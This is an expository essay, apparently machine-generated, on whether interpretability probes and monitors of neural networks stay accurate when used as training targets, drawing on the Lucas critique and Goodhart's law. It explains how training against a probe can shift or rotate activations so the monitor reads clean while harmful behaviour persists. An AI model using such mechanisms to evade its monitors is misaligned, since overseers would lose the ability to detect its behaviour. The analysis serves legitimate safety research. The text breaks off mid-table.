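# Whether interpretability models of a network survive being used as training targets

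## Descriptions of a network and how they enter training

Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside a neural network. They produce descriptions, such as a formula that picks out toxic text from the network's internal numbers or a diagram of the parts that together carry out one task. Researchers have traditionally used these descriptions to inspect or monitor a network after training, but some now use them in the training itself. That raises a problem that economists call the Lucas critique, which is that a relationship measured under one set of pressures can fail once somebody acts on it to change the system.

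### Weights, activations and training

A neural network passes an input through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and even a small language model has hundreds of millions of weights. The weights stay fixed after training. Activations, the numbers that the units compute, change with every input. The activations of one layer form a list, or vector, usually written as h. Nobody programs what the activations mean. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, the first layers of an image network may learn during training to detect edges, and deeper layers may learn to detect faces.

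Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network did on an example. For a language model, the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Gradient descent reduces the loss in small steps. At each step, an algorithm uses the chain rule of calculus to work backwards from the loss through the layers and find how a slight change in each weight would change the loss. These rates of change make up the gradient. Every weight then moves a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Developers first train the network this way on a vast body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples.

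Reinforcement learning suits tasks where it is easier to grade an answer than to write one. The network produces an output, a person or a program gives it a score, called the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more probable. Gradients still update the weights, but they pass through the probability that the network gave to its own output rather than through the grader, so the grader can be a black box.

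### Four kinds of description

The simplest description is a probe. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it as a classifier that learns to predict a concept from the activations of another model. A linear probe computes the score

w·h + b

where w holds one number for each activation in h and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its number in w, adds up the products and adds b. Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples, so that texts with the property score high and texts without it score low, and a standard formula turns the score into a probability. In geometrical terms w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it. Such a probe detects a correlation. As Sharkey and colleagues warn, it can succeed on activations that play no part in producing the network's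 output.

Unlike a probe, which finds only a concept chosen in advance, a sparse autoencoder starts without one. It is a small second network that rewrites h as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and then rebuilds h from that list. Each entry in the list is a feature and corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Researchers name a feature after looking at the texts on which it is most active. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave the name "toxic persona" to a feature that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Rebuilding h from the features loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues report a case in which replacing activations in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from 16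 million features raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A circuit describes how parts of a network work together. Researchers treat the network as a graph, with components or features as the nodes and their influence on one another as the edges, and look for the subgraph that performs a given task. They find it largely by intervening on activations. For example, they take activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is", insert them into a run on "the capital of France is", and see which insertions change the output from Paris to Rome. A circuit that matches the whole network well on average may still match it poorly on a single input.

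The last kind of description is the model's own written reasoning, which can be read without access to activations. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor, often another language model, can read that text and flag what looks wrong. (A probe used for the same purpose is also called a monitor.) Wang and colleagues used a model to count how often the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini mentioned a persona other than ChatGPT, and the count was higher after training that rewarded bad advice. Written reasoning is only partly faithful to the process behind the answer, so this description can also be wrong.

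Sharkey and colleagues urge researchers to treat every description of a network as a hypothesis until it has made good predictions. They also distinguish understanding a fixed model from understanding how its mechanisms change as it learns. A description usually comes from the first kind of work, in which someone fits it to one set of weights.

### One probe, three uses

Toxicity is a convenient example because anyone can check the text. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, fitted a linear probe to the last layer of GPT-2 medium, a small language model, using 90% of a set of 561,808 online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. The probe classified 94% of the remaining comments correctly. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) reports accuracies between 91.0% and 96.1% for similar probes on four models. This is the first use, reading a finished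 model, and it does not change the model.

Accuracy depends on the threshold between toxic and non-toxic. The AUC avoids this by measuring the chance that a randomly picked toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly picked non-toxic one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it would not change if training lowered every score by the same amount, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would start to miss toxic texts.

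The second use is to compare finished models and perhaps keep one of them. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) fitted toxicity probes to models pretrained with and without toxic data. The probes were more accurate on average in the model that had seen toxic data. Wang and colleagues compared versions of GPT-4o after fine-tuning on good or bad advice. Bad advice in one narrow domain made the model malicious on unrelated questions too, and the rise in the toxic-persona feature separated the malicious versions from the others without error. The feature also rose when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the behavioural test still gave a score of zero at that level.

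This kind of selection favors models that fool the probe, but it doesn't change any weights in response to the score. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the difference with a general test of whether a model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend. Suppose that 10 of every 100 trained models are aligned, and that the test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. Then 9 aligned models and 9 misaligned models pass, so a developer who discards failures until a model passes has an even chance of ending up with an aligned one. Now suppose that the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the loss, and that a small change in weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass. The post guesses that the chance of getting an aligned model then stays near 10%, because training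 turns detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment.

The 50% figure follows arithmetically from the assumptions, but the 10% figure is a judgement about where gradient descent will go, and it depends heavily on the premise that the test is easy to get around. Selection also has limits. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass the test, about 2% of the models that pass will be aligned.

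The third use is to train the network on the probe's score, in one of three ways. The score can be a term in the loss, so that gradients pass back through the probe into the activations and on to the weights that produce them. It can be a reward for the network's outputs, in which case no gradient passes through the probe. It can also be used to select the texts that the network then trains on with an ordinary loss.

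Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried the loss route and the choice of examples on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, in a version without safety training. They had the model reply to toxic online comments, averaged the activations of one layer over each reply, and let a separate text classifier decide whether the reply was toxic. Each probe learned from 500 such replies. For the loss route they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments with

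total loss = language-modelling loss + λ · p(h)

where p(h) is the probe's probability of toxicity and λ sets the weight of the penalty; they used λ = 1. The probe was a fixed probe: its own parameters did not change during this training. The intended application is a model that has to learn from unfiltered text without picking up its tone.

When the probe was used to choose examples, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. The reply with the lowest probe score became the preferred one, and the reply with the highest score became the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard fine-tuning method, then raised the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones. A probe can enter training this way without much notice. Lee and colleagues, who were studying how DPO changes a network, used their own toxicity probe to steer the generation of the toxic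 text in each of their 24,576 training pairs.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, also trained with a reward, but for a different concept, factual error. They used probes to score a model's attempts to retract or correct its own doubtful claims, and reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The probes ran on the activations of a frozen copy of the model from the start of training, so the weights being trained could affect the reward only through the text they produced.

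### Whether the description is still true

Researchers fit a description to a network with weights θ₀, and training that uses the description produces new weights θ₁, of which the description may no longer be true. The toxicity probe's w and b, for example, were fitted to activations from θ₀, but after training they are applied to activations from θ₁. A lower score may mean that the network has become less toxic, or that it is as toxic as before but now represents toxicity in a way that w does not detect, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

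Measuring how far the weights have moved also doesn't help much. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, DPO cut the toxicity of GPT-2's output from 0.453 to 0.208, as scored automatically, while each block of weights stayed almost identical to its original, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. The components that promoted toxic words were still there, but the network had learned to avoid activating them.

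The check therefore needs other measures. Wehner and Fritz used the text classifier, held-out probes, which were not used in training, and retrained probes, which they fitted to the changed network's activations. The toxicity rate in the table is the share of replies the classifier marked as toxic when the network responded to 100 new toxic comments. Before training, this rate was 0.22 to 0.23.

| Training | Toxicity rate | AUC, training probe | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
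|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe in the loss | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| DPO, text classifier picks the pairs | 0.11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe picks the pairs | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |

When the probe was in the loss, it became somewhat worse at ranking replies, but a retrained probe did as well as before, so toxicity was still readable from the activations, along a slightly different direction. When the probe was used only to pick the pairs, its AUC held steady. The largest drop came in the run that used no probe. Evidently a description can go out of date under training that doesn't use it, and without a comparison run we can conclude little from a fall in AUC after training against a probe. These results come from a single random seed, and on 100 replies the difference between 0.38 and 0.35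 is three replies, so the table is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a finding about probes.

A probe's failures are easier to detect for toxicity than for deception, because a classifier that reads the text can catch toxicity the probe misses. Deception may leave no sign in the text, so the probe may be the only check available. Wehner and Fritz worry, citing Goodhart's law, that a monitor may become unreliable once it is used as a target, and some critics hold that developers should not train on interpretability tools at all. In *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, for example, training against a frozen probe moved the model's activations across the probe's fixed boundary, but the model's answers remained largely harmful, so anyone relying on the probe would have judged the training successful.

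When the researchers kept refitting the probe during training, harmful compliance fell substantially, and a newly fitted probe could still separate harmful from harmless activations in the final model. But training against a probe might improve a network's behaviour on every training example and still leave the probe unresponsive to the activations that accompany bad behaviour. The developers would then have a better model but no working detector for the cases that training did not cover.

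## The Lucas critique and what carries over to neural networks

A probe that ranks replies correctly today may misrank them once a developer trains on its score. Economists met a similar problem with the statistical models they supplied to governments. By the early 1970s, large models of the economy could forecast output and inflation well a few quarters ahead, so economists also used them to compare policies by entering a different path for taxes or the money supply and reading off the predicted result. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that success at forecasting gave no support to using the models to compare policies, and that such simulations contained "no useful information" about a new policy's effects.

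The equations in these models summarise people's choices, such as how much households spend, how much firms invest and how much producers supply at a given price. People base those choices partly on the policy they expect, so when the policy changes, their choices change and the old equations no longer describe them. Lucas's argument applies even to an equation that was exactly true before the change. Similarly, a probe that is perfectly accurate on the original network could become inaccurate once the network is trained against it.

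Lucas claimed little originality. He found most of his essay implicit in work by Milton Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight, and he credited Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen, among the founders of econometrics, with anticipating his criticisms. In the 1930s and 1940s, the Norwegian economists Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo had already named the property at issue, calling a relation autonomous to the extent that it still holds when other parts of the system change. Haavelmo's example of a relation with little autonomy was the one between a car's speed and the position of its accelerator on a flat, dry road. A driver can measure this relation and use it to hold a chosen speed, but it can break down as soon as some part of the car changes, and it doesn't explain how the engine works.

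### The Phillips curve in numbers

The Phillips curve is the observed tendency of inflation to be higher when unemployment is lower. Suppose that the true relation is

π = πᵉ + 0.5(5 − u)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation that people expect and u is unemployment, all in percent. At 5% unemployment people get the inflation they expected, and each point of unemployment below 5% adds half a point. Suppose also that people expected 2% throughout the years for which an economist has data. In those years the relation reduces to

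π = 4.5 − 0.5u

and the economist, who has no data on expectations, finds that this line fits perfectly. It seems to offer the government a bargain: cut unemployment from 5% to 3%, and inflation rises only from 2% to 3%.

The government holds unemployment at 3%. If people expect each year's inflation to match the previous year's, inflation rises by one percentage point a year.

| Year of the policy | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Forecast from the fitted line |
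|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| 3 | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| 4 | 5% | 6% | 3% |

The fitted slope was correct. The error came from treating 4.5 as a constant of the economy, when it included the old expectation of 2% inflation. More data from the same years would not have revealed this, because expectations did not change during them. The original equation, which includes πᵉ, holds in every row. If people understand the policy from the start, so that expected and actual inflation are equal, the equation gives u = 5, and no steady rate of inflation keeps unemployment at 3%.

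Lucas worked with output instead of unemployment, and in his version the slope moves as well. Sellers in many separate markets see the price of their own good but not the general price level. When their price rises unexpectedly, they have to guess how much of the rise is general inflation, which gives them no reason to produce more, and how much reflects demand for their own good, which does. Let τ² be the variance of relative prices and σ² the variance of the general price level around its expected value. Sellers attribute to their own market a share

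s = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

of the surprise, and output rises by s times a constant, β, which measures how readily they shift production from one period to another. With τ² = σ² the share is one half. A policy that makes demand more erratic and quadruples σ² cuts the share to one fifth, so the same surprise then raises output by less than half as much.

### Behaviour as a function of policy

In the models that Lucas criticised, the economy moved according to

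yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where yₜ is the state of the economy in period t, xₜ is policy and εₜ is a random shock. The parameters θ are the numbers that the economist estimates, such as the 4.5 and the 0.5 above. To evaluate a policy, economists varied x and held θ fixed. Lucas replaced the single equation with two:

xₜ = G(yₜ, λ, ηₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ)

The first is a rule for setting policy, with parameters λ and its own shocks η. Changing λ changes both what the government does and θ, which describes how people respond. The economist therefore has to estimate the function θ(λ) rather than a single value of θ.

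The effect on θ can be large. An earlier study of investment tax credits treated every change in the credit as permanent. But governments often use these credits to fight recessions, and a firm that expects a credit to lapse has an extra reason to invest now. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, Lucas calculated an effect on firms' desired capital about 4.5 times as large as the permanent-credit method gives.

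The remedy is to look for parameters that do not change with policy, which later economists called deep or structural. In the model of sellers, β depends on tastes and technology, and there is no obvious reason for τ² to vary with demand policy, whereas σ² does. An economist who knows β and τ² can work out the slope under a policy that nobody has tried. The method also requires people to know the policy rule. Lucas saw little hope of predicting how they would respond to a series of unexplained government decisions.

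Forecasters already had an easier remedy. They re-estimated their equations often and adjusted a constant whenever recent forecasts had erred in one direction. Lucas agreed that this kept short-term forecasts accurate. But it did not help predict the effects of a new policy, because a refitted equation describes how people behave under recent policies. Economists also could not count on parameters to change slowly. For instance, if people knew that an income-tax surcharge was temporary, they would immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income.

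### How much the critique matters in practice

The theory does not show how big these effects are. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected the articles in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas and found virtually no empirical support for the critique in them. They also tested whether a relation for British money demand stayed stable while the processes behind its inputs changed, and took the result as a refutation. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a statistical review of the literature, found that support for the critique disappeared once it discounted models with questionable specifications.

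Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, used simulations to look for an explanation. He built an artificial economy in which people look ahead and know the central bank's rule, so that the critique holds by construction. In each run, he changed the rule after 120 quarters, by about as much as economists estimate that the US Federal Reserve changed its own around 1980, and then simulated another 120 quarters. He then fitted a model without expectations, the kind Lucas had warned against, and applied a standard test for a break in its parameters, set to give false positives 5% of the time. The test detected the real break in about 6% of runs for the typical combination of model and rule, and in 15.8% at best. When he roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, the best figure rose to 45.4%.

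The parameters θ can look stable either because the policy λ barely changed or because θ responds weakly to λ. The Federal Reserve's rule had changed a good deal, so Rudebusch favoured the second explanation. In his equations, if people only look backwards and follow fixed habits, θ does not depend on λ at all and the critique does not apply. He cautioned, however, that a model that survived past policy changes may not be suitable for analysing policies outside that experience.

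Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, objected that the standard test for parameter changes assumes the random errors around the fitted equations have constant variance. When a central bank starts reacting more strongly to inflation, the parameters change, but the economy also becomes calmer and the errors shrink. In their simulations, the error variance fell by more than half for output and inflation. The standard test detected the parameter changes in those two equations at most 10% of the time, and allowing for the change in variance raised the detection rate about fivefold. They report that the corrected test also detects the break in US data. The correction made much less difference when they simulated a switch between two policies that both responded firmly to inflation.

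Building a model from tastes and technology doesn't guarantee stability either. Federal Reserve economists Estrella and Fuhrer presented evidence that some forward-looking models may be less stable than backward-looking ones that fit the data better. Whether a model is structural is an empirical question, as Lucas and Thomas Sargent wrote in a passage that Rudebusch quotes. The dispute over testing is also relevant to probes, because a small experiment can miss a real change.

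### From an economy to a network

Searches for published work that applies Lucas's argument to interpretability found none, so the mapping in this table is this text's own.

| In an economy | In a trained network |
|---|---|
| Policy rule, with parameters λ | Training objective: the loss or reward, the data, the weight of any penalty |
| Decision rules of households and firms | Weights |
| Inflation, output and other data | Activations and outputs |
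| Estimated relation, such as the fitted Phillips curve | Probe or other description |
| Re-estimated relation | Retrained probe |
| Tastes and technology | Perhaps computations that any network needs for the task |

On this mapping, training reaches weights θ(λ), and a researcher fits a probe's w and b at one value of λ. When Wehner and Fritz added their toxicity probe to the loss with weight λ = 1, they changed the policy from λ = 0 to λ = 1. A fixed probe, like the line π = 4.5 − 0.5u, may depend on something that never varied in the data. If every toxic text in the probe's training set was also angry, the probe could be detecting anger. Testing it on more texts of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, which would only show up once the network learned to write toxic text that was polite.

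Some evidence suggests that a network's training objective affects how interpretable it is, even when behaviour does not differ. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared models that researchers had deliberately given odd habits, matching the strength of the habit across training methods. The objective substantially affected interpretability. By one auditing method, models that learned a habit by imitating a trained teacher were on average 2.5 times less interpretable than models of the same architecture trained on it directly. The last row of the table is much more speculative. Economists can name tastes and technology as candidates for what policy does not change, but interpretability researchers have no equally obvious candidates.

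### Where the mapping breaks down

Lucas's mechanism depends on expectations, whereas gradient descent changes each weight according to the current loss, without forecasting the next objective. But his reasoning also needs decision rules that are optimal for the situation and an optimum that shifts with policy. Training roughly meets both conditions because a network's weights respond to the objective. This distinguishes a network from Rudebusch's backward-looking economy, where the critique has no force because people are assumed to follow fixed habits. Gradient descent often settles close to where it started, so the result also depends on the initial weights, the order of the data and the length of training. A description of the network may therefore survive a new objective only because training was too short to make it inaccurate.

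The network can also come under pressure from the measured relation itself. Households do not move in the direction of an economist's coefficients, but on the loss route activations do something very similar. The penalty λ · p(h) in Wehner and Fritz's experiment has the derivative

λ · p(1 − p) · w

with respect to h. Gradient descent therefore presses the activations directly against w, the researcher's own estimate, although the weights may not be able to produce exactly that movement. This is more precise pressure than anything in Lucas's examples. The reward route is closer to the economic case, because w affects the weights only through the scores of outputs.

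The closest published work, Hennessy and Goodhart's *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), studies a statistician who fits a linear model to honest data and then publishes it to people who can alter their own data at a cost. (Machine-learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for predictions that change what they predict.) Suppose changing item j of the data by a costs cⱼa²/2. A person who wants a higher score will change the item by βⱼ/cⱼ, where βⱼ is its coefficient in the model. If cⱼ is the same for every item, the changes point along the vector of coefficients, much as the gradient of the penalty points along w.

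With coefficients of 0.5 and 0.2 and costs of 1, everybody's score rises by 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. The ranking and therefore the AUC stay the same, but too many people now pass a fixed threshold. The statistician can fix this by subtracting 0.29 in advance. If the cost depends on the size of the change relative to the true value, the coefficients themselves need correcting. Hennessy and Goodhart present their approach as an answer to Lucas's critique in machine learning, and it works because their statistician knows the costs. The counterpart for a network would be the performance it loses when its activations move along w, which a developer would have to find by experiment. A blog post, *Can Transformers Escape the Lucas Critique?*, applies Lucas's argument to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

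Developers have a large advantage over economists because they can run repeated experiments. Rudebusch's 120 quarters amount to thirty years, and economists cannot rerun a country's history under different policies. A developer can train copies of a network under several values of λ, fit a new probe to each, and so estimate θ(λ) by experiment. It may also be possible to estimate small responses without retraining. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes earlier work on susceptibility, the rate at which the expected value of a measured quantity changes as the data distribution shifts. Researchers estimate it by sampling weights near the current ones. The paper's own method is to continue training, first comparing the variation between repeated continuations with the differences between saved versions of the network. Without that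 comparison, a researcher could mistake random variation for a response to the objective.

Re-measuring a network has the same limit as refitting an economic forecasting equation. A retrained probe can show how the network represents toxicity after training on one objective, but not how the network will represent it after training on the next. Retraining the probe also requires new labels, which are hard to get for deception.

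### Goodhart's law

Wehner and Fritz cited Goodhart's law rather than the Lucas critique when they worried about training on a monitor. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

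Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, treat the Lucas critique as a closely related idea and define a Goodhart effect more narrowly, as optimisation that destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy used for it. They distinguish four variants. In regressional Goodhart the proxy is the goal plus noise,

M = G + noise

so choosing a high M also chooses lucky noise. If G and the noise are independent and normal, with mean zero and equal variances, a model with M = 4 has an expected G of only 2. Such a model is still better than average. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the noise has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, M and G can be negatively correlated among the top scorers.

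Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the system outside the range in which anyone observed the relationship. A linear probe might work on ordinary activations and fail on much larger ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behaviour can change sharply.

In causal Goodhart, an intervention changes the link between the proxy and the goal. A teacher can raise test scores by altering them, without students learning any more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model, a network that learns to score answers, which scores longer answers higher because informative answers tend to be long. Training for a high score can then produce longer answers that are no better. Penalising a probe's score could likewise lower the score without removing what the probe was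 meant to detect.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly apocryphal story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India, which led people to breed cobras. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this variant aside because its models were too weak for adversarial strategies, but warned that later models might not be. If a model chose its answers by anticipating how training would respond to them, that anticipation would also be a counterpart to people's expectations in Lucas's argument.

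Lucas's argument applies even without a proxy or a target. Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes, for instance, ended up least accurate after a run that used no probe. A change of objective that makes an untargeted probe less accurate is a Lucas problem without a Goodhart problem. A Goodhart problem can also occur without a Lucas problem. If a developer picks the best of a hundred finished models by probe score, the relation between score and behaviour doesn't change, but the chosen model's score is probably due partly to luck. Training on a probe's score can cause both problems, and a retrained probe can help distinguish them.

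### A working definition of a structural description

It would be too much to ask that a description survive any training whatever, since enough training can turn a network into a different one. A more useful standard is relative. A description is structural relative to a class of training objectives if it stays accurate, without refitting, after training under any objective in that class. In symbols, let D be a description that a researcher fitted at weights θ₀, let Λ be the class of objectives, and let A(D, θ) be the accuracy of D on a network with weights θ. D is structural relative to Λ if

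A(D, θ(λ)) ≥ a for every λ in Λ

where each training run starts from θ₀ and a is the lowest acceptable accuracy. The claim has no definite meaning until somebody states the class, the length of training, the test inputs, the measure of accuracy and the value of a.

Whether Wehner and Fritz's training probe passes depends on those choices. With 0.95 as the lowest acceptable AUC, it passes after ordinary fine-tuning but fails after fine-tuning with the probe in the loss. With 0.90, it passes both times. For a developer who relies on a fixed classification threshold, accuracy at that threshold is a better measure than AUC.

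A circuit's accuracy could mean how closely it reproduces the network's output. Several circuits can explain the same behaviour, so one may pass where another fails. If a retrained probe succeeds where the fixed probe fails, the old w and b are not structural, but retraining may be enough for a developer who can refit the probe before each use.

Experiments can test only some members of Λ. Good results under several small penalties are some evidence that a similar small penalty is safe, but weaker evidence about a penalty ten times as large or a different use of the score. It is most important to state whether Λ includes objectives that use the description itself, because a probe that stays accurate through ordinary fine-tuning may be a reliable monitor of that training and still fail as a training target.

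## What can change when a network is trained against a description

If a developer adds a toxicity probe's score to the loss, the score will almost certainly fall. It could fall for several reasons, only one of which the developer wanted.

The network may stop writing toxic replies, so there is less toxicity to detect. Alternatively, the representation may move. The network writes the same replies as before, and its activations still differ between toxic and polite text, but the old w and b no longer pick out the difference. A new probe of the same kind, fitted to the changed network, finds it again. In a worse case, no probe of that kind can find it, for example because no single direction separates toxic from polite text any more. Finally, the behaviour may change into a form that the labels miss. If the text classifier that supplies the labels recognises insults but not polite contempt,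 and the network switches to polite contempt, the classifier will label its replies non-toxic.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued for more research on such training in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). A reader's comment under the post divides the possibilities in nearly the same way but omits the case of missed labels.

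Behaviour and representation can also change independently. In an example from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a network trained against a harmfulness probe answered a request about bombs with a harmless recipe. A newly fitted probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", so the concept was still detectable.

### A shift along the probe's direction

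Suppose the probe's scores are normally distributed around +2 for toxic replies and −2 for non-toxic ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 0, the probe flags 97.7% of toxic replies (its recall) and 2.3% of non-toxic ones (its false-alarm rate). Now suppose training lowers every score by the same amount.

| Shift | Toxic average | Non-toxic average | Recall at threshold 0 | False alarms | AUC |
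|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | −2 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.998 |
| −2 | 0 | −4 | 50% | 0.003% | 0.998 |
| −4 | −2 | −6 | 2.3% | almost none | 0.998 |

The AUC does not change because the order of the scores stays the same. The difference between a random toxic score and a random non-toxic one has mean 4 and standard deviation √2, so it is positive with probability Φ(4/√2) ≈ 0.998, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

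In the last row, the network is exactly as toxic as before, though a developer who watches only the number of flagged replies would think the training had worked. Only the constant b is out of date, so moving the threshold from 0 to −4 restores the original recall and false-alarm rate. The developer could estimate this correction from non-toxic replies alone, since their average fell from −2 to −6, but would need some labelled toxic replies to check that those moved by the same amount.

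When their training probe lost a little accuracy, Wehner and Fritz suspected that fine-tuning had lowered its scores but mostly kept their order, so that a lower threshold would recover much of the loss. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* shows such a shift directly in networks trained against a fixed probe.

### When the old direction goes blank

No threshold on a probe's scores can separate two classes whose scores have the same distribution. Suppose that toxic and non-toxic replies both end up around −2 along w, but a second direction, at right angles to w, now separates them, with toxic replies at +2 and non-toxic ones at −2. The old probe's AUC is now 0.5. A retrained probe that uses the second direction has an AUC of 0.998, as good as the old probe's was originally.

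The old probe's AUC can fall only slightly even when the network changes how it represents something a lot. If the line between the two class averages keeps its length of 4 but turns away from w by an angle α, the gap along w is 4 cos α and the old probe's AUC is Φ(4 cos α/√2). The AUC is then 0.977 after a turn of 45 degrees, 0.921 after 60 degrees and 0.688 after 80 degrees.

An early case comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language systems use to represent words. Researchers had tried to remove gender bias by deleting each neutral word's component along a gender direction, roughly "he" minus "she", so a probe on that direction would read zero for every such word. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 5,000 words that were most biased before the deletion, trained a new classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000. Its accuracy at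 predicting the words' original gender association was 88.9%, compared with 98.3% on the unedited embeddings.

Gonen and Goldberg's classifier could draw curved boundaries, so this result alone does not show that a linear probe would have worked. But they also sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters by distance, without labels, and the clusters matched the original gender associations for 92.5% of the words. The boundary between two such clusters is flat, so a linear probe could have separated them. Gonen and Goldberg argue that the gender direction can be used to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

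The angle between the old w and the retrained one is weak evidence of a turn until it is compared with the angle between two probes of the unchanged network, which can be large. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten probes to the same network, each on a different 500 replies, and the average cosine similarity between their weight vectors was only 0.25, or an angle of about 75 degrees.

Training can also make information in a representation unreadable to every linear probe without removing it. Suppose half of the toxic replies are centered at (+2, +2) and half at (−2, −2), while half of the non-toxic replies are centered at (+2, −2) and half at (−2, +2), with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate around these centers. Both classes are spread symmetrically around zero along any direction, so every linear probe has an AUC of 0.5. A probe that uses the sign of the two coordinates' product is right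 about 96% of the time.

### What the penalty rewards

These shifts and turns matter because a penalty on the probe's score favours them as much as it favours better behaviour. This is because of the penalty's gradient with respect to h, given earlier as λ · p(1 − p) · w. By the chain rule, the factor p(1 − p) is the derivative of the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) with respect to the score z = w·h + b, and w is the derivative of z with respect to h. Gradient descent therefore pushes h along −w.

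The gradient does not use the reply's label. Its p(1 − p) factor is 0.105 both for a reply with a score of +2, where p is 0.88, and for a reply with a score of −2, where p is 0.12. The penalty therefore pushes typical toxic and typical non-toxic replies equally hard in the same direction, which is how a common shift would begin.

The push has to act through the weights, and some weights make it very easy to shift the layer's output by the same amount for every input. Suppose the layer adds a constant vector c to its output, as many layers do. The gradient with respect to c is the average of λp(1 − p)w over the batch, so every step moves c along −w. If w has length 1, subtracting 4w from c produces the last row of the table above for every input.

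Writing a polite reply instead of a toxic one would also lower the score from +2 to −2 and the penalty from 0.88λ to 0.12λ. The penalty depends only on the score, so it rewards both changes equally.

In practice, the loss route rewards better behaviour even less directly, because the gradient treats the text as fixed. Wehner and Fritz applied their penalty while the network processed comments from a dataset. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the network generated its own completions, but the gradients passed through the activations on those completions and not through the choice of words. Behaviour improves only if later layers use the changed activations when they choose the next word. If those layers read toxicity along w, pushing activations along −w may make toxic words less likely. But later layers can also learn to correct for the shift, and if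 the training text is toxic, doing so lowers the language-modelling loss.

A different penalty changes the size of the push but leaves the ambiguity in place. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used, for a single linear probe, the average over tokens (words or parts of words) of

max(0, 1 + z)

For each token, the gradient of this loss with respect to h is proportional to w while z is above −1, and zero once z is below −1 and safely past the threshold. With λp, the gradient nearly vanishes when the probe is very confident (at z = 8, p(1 − p) is about 0.0003), but this loss keeps its full gradient on such tokens. Like λp, it doesn't specify how the network should lower z.

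### Training takes the cheaper change

Since the penalty treats the two changes alike, the outcome depends on how much each one raises the rest of the loss. With λ = 1, moving a toxic reply's score from +2 to −2 lowers the penalty by 0.76. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that writing politely raises the language-modelling loss by 0.50, because the training text is toxic, and that a shift along w raises it by only 0.01.

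| λ | Saving in the penalty | Net gain from polite replies | Net gain from a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | −0.12 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3.81 | 3.31 | 3.80 |

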